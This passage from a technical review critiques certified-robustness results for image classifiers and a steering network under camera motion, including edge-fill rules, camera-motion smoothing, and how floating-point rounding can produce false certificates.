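| Pitch, 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |
| Time-outs | 0 | 2 | 178 |

The paper reports no attack, so its table doesn't establish its conclusion that even adversarially trained networks can be highly vulnerable to camera motion, though that may be true. Verification may have timed out on some of the uncertified images, or found only spurious counterexamples that no camera motion produces.

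The problem is clearest on GTSRB. Six motions on 100 images make 600 cases, and the solver timed out on 178 of them, after an average verification time of nearly 90 minutes. A more detailed table in the same paper marks time-outs in brackets but shows none for GTSRB. The other 422 cases ended without a certificate, but the paper doesn't separate real failures from spurious ones. A second, wider CIFAR10 network has a certified rate of 6% for yaw with 50 time-outs, so a longer time limit alone could raise the rate to as much as 56%.

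The enclosures were also wide. Durand and colleagues mention parameter splitting as the usual remedy for large ranges, but their reported results use one enclosure for each range. On MNIST, the certified rate for yaw falls from 76% for a range of 1 degree to 25% for 5 degrees and 0% for 10 degrees.

Real failures are still likely to explain some of the shortfall, since a yaw or pitch of 5 degrees moves the picture by about 4 pixels. Testing 51 angles on each of the 100 images would show how much they explain, and would take only 5,100 runs of the network.

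### The runway classifier

Durand and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach or abort it. They chose a low-criticality task, following 2024 recommendations from the US and EU aviation regulators (FAA and EASA). In their view, certification in regulated fields requires formal guarantees under foreseeable operating conditions, but they don't say what certified rate would be high enough.

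The pictures come from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches, and were reduced to 32×32 pixels to make verification feasible. A picture counts as positive if the runway covers more than 25 pixels and as negative if it covers less than one. Durand and colleagues excluded the pictures in between. The network classified 594 of 656 test pictures correctly. Durand and colleagues drew a sample of these 594 for verification, and VENUS certified 16% of the sample for translations of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

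The paper interprets these rates as limited robustness. The translation result is hard to interpret without the camera's height. At 100 metres, roughly 2 kilometres before touchdown on a usual 3-degree approach, a sideways movement of 10 centimetres shears the picture by one part in a thousand. Content 16 rows from the centre shifts by 0.016 pixels, so even a pixel on a black-and-white edge changes by only about 4 of 255 brightness levels. So small a change seems unlikely to alter most of the predictions, especially as the training included random shifts, rotations and perspective changes. Loose bounds or time-outs seem a more likely cause, but the paper gives no figures that would settle this.

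### What fills the edge of the frame

When a camera turns, new scenery enters the picture at one edge. A program that transforms a stored picture has to fill in those pixels some other way. Programs usually fill them with black, but the verifier by Yang and colleagues can also apply other rules by first extending the picture on all sides, then transforming it and cropping the result to the original size.

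Durand and colleagues compared five rules for yaw on 100 CIFAR10 images:

| Filling rule | 0° to 2.5° | 0° to 5° |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 34% | 7% |
| Grey | 33% | 7% |
| Repeat the edge pixels | 42% | 8% |
| Mirror the picture | 42% | 9% |
| Wrap around from the opposite edge | 35% | 7% |

Repeating or mirroring content raised the certified rate by 8 points at the smaller range. Grey fill did no better than black, which suggests that the artificial border causes more of the trouble than its darkness. At 5 degrees the choice of fill made almost no difference, and mirroring the GTSRB pictures left the results unchanged.

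A certificate under one rule doesn't imply a certificate under another, and none of the five rules reproduces what a turning camera would record. If the camera's frame is larger than the part the network uses, a verifier could fill the edge with real content instead, as long as the motion stays within the spare margin.

### Smoothing over camera positions

With a three-dimensional map of the scene, there is no need to assume that the scene is flat or to invent a border. *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a dense point cloud of a whole room. For any camera position, a program projects the coloured points onto the image plane and keeps the nearest one at each pixel.

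The smoothed classifier draws random camera movements around the current position, projects a picture from the point cloud for each, and takes a majority vote. Projecting each picture directly from the point cloud avoids repeated interpolation. Movements along one axis add up, so the certified radius has the same formula as for rotation angles, except that σ is in metres. Certifying a distance of σ requires the top class to receive more than about 84% of the votes.

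The test scenes were simulated and showed 20 household objects on a table in an otherwise empty room of 3 by 3 metres, each seen from six directions. Hu and colleagues used σ = 0.1 metres and 1,000 random movements per image. With a ResNet-18, the smaller of their two networks, they certified 81.7% of the 120 test images for movements of up to 0.1 metres along the viewing direction, with 99% confidence. The network's clean accuracy was 84.2%. Its empirical accuracy, measured at 100 camera positions per image, equalled its certified accuracy. For the larger ResNet-50, the two differed by one image.

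The method works only where such a map exists and still matches the room. Each prediction also needs a new set of projected pictures. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduces this work by adding the noise to pixels instead of camera positions. Its method projects pictures at closely spaced positions along the path, then takes a vote among the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of each picture, much as in TSS.

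The covering argument for camera motion is simpler than the one for rotated photographs. A pixel keeps the same colour as long as the same point stays in front, then jumps to a new value. If the camera positions are close enough together, every pixel of an in-between picture therefore matches that pixel in one of the two neighbouring pictures. If the neighbours are a Euclidean distance D apart, the squared distances from the in-between picture to each of them add up to D², so the nearer one is at most D/√2 away. The certificate holds if D/√2 is smaller than the radius that the votes guarantee for every pair of neighbours.

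The abstract reports about 80% certified accuracy with 30% of the projected images. Elsewhere the paper describes the 80% as relative to the earlier method, so the absolute rate may be lower. One version needs only the points visible in a single frame, which a depth camera can supply, but it must assume that hidden points project close to visible ones.

Deterministic verification from a point cloud is also possible. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, a 2023 workshop paper, combines densely spaced projections with linear bounds and reports less computation than smoothing for small movements. In the same simulated room, the benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses translations such as 0.00001 metres, which is 10,000 times smaller than the 0.1 metres certified by smoothing. It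 also uses rotations such as 0.00025 degrees, and its pictures are 32×56 pixels.

### A certified range for a steering angle

A network that steers a car outputs a steering angle rather than a class. Yang and colleagues certify a range that contains every angle the network can output when the camera picture rotates by up to 2 degrees either way. Their verifier, FGV, splits these rotations into 4,000 cells, bounds the output for each and takes the smallest range that contains all the bounds. The pictures come from a Udacity driving dataset and measure 66×200 pixels.

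| Training | Average error without rotation | Average width of certified range |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 6.07° | 180° |
| Augmentation and dropout | 4.85° | 178° |
| Certified geometric training | 5.36° | 5.43° |

Dropout switches off random neurons during training to reduce overfitting. The first two ranges are useless because they allow almost any steering angle from full left to full right. They are this wide because interval bounds are loose for ordinary networks, and Yang and colleagues don't report how far the outputs actually move. With certified training, a rotation can change the output by at most 5.43 degrees on average. Certification took 0.11 seconds per image.

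Yang and colleagues also report a "certified" average error of 8.05 degrees, but this isn't a guaranteed upper limit. They average the errors at the lower and upper ends of the certified ranges separately, then report the larger average. If the range runs from 5 degrees below the true angle to the true angle on one image, and from the true angle to 5 degrees above it on another, both averages are 2.5 degrees, although the output could be wrong by 5 degrees on each image. Adding the average width of the range to the average ordinary error gives a safe limit of about 10.8 degrees (5.36 + 5.43) on the average error. Even that limit applies only to individual images and doesn't show that the car would stay in its lane.

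Object detectors need a similar certificate, because they output the corners of a box as well as a class. Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, ultimately want to verify networks that detect runways, but so far they have certified only classifiers. They rule out smoothing because they require deterministic guarantees. Other researchers have extended smoothing to detectors that combine a camera with lidar, guaranteeing that the system still finds the car and places its box accurately enough. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) verifies a robot's actions, also with probabilistic guarantees.

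### Proofs for real numbers, networks with rounded ones

Floating-point rounding was already known to make complete verifiers issue false certificates. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether the same can happen with a more conservative certifier, whose slack might absorb the rounding errors. The experiments cover small pixel changes, not spatial transformations, but the problem applies to both.

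The certifier in the test multiplies the network's Lipschitz constant by the allowed pixel change ε and certifies an image if the result is smaller than the margin. The check takes milliseconds, and recent work applies it to models with a billion parameters. The certifier's own calculations were exact and its developers had formally verified it, but Murray found false certificates on all three ordinary networks tested. These occurred only for pixel changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in Euclidean distance. At the usual limits, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none.

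An attacker who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding destroys much of the small signal that the network relies on. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of them, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. Using the same method, Murray refuted 204 certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR10.

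The remedy is to bound the rounding error as well and require the margin to exceed it. Murray's certifier does this and rejects every refuted certificate, with little loss of certified accuracy except on CIFAR10. Other tools lose more, such as the GPU version of DeepPoly in ERAN, which certified almost nothing on four of five networks once it accounted for 32-bit rounding.

A geometric verifier has one more source of rounding error, the software that rotates or projects the image. These errors are probably far too small to matter for an ordinary network with a clear margin. They matter most when the proved margin is close to zero or the weights come from someone the user doesn't trust.
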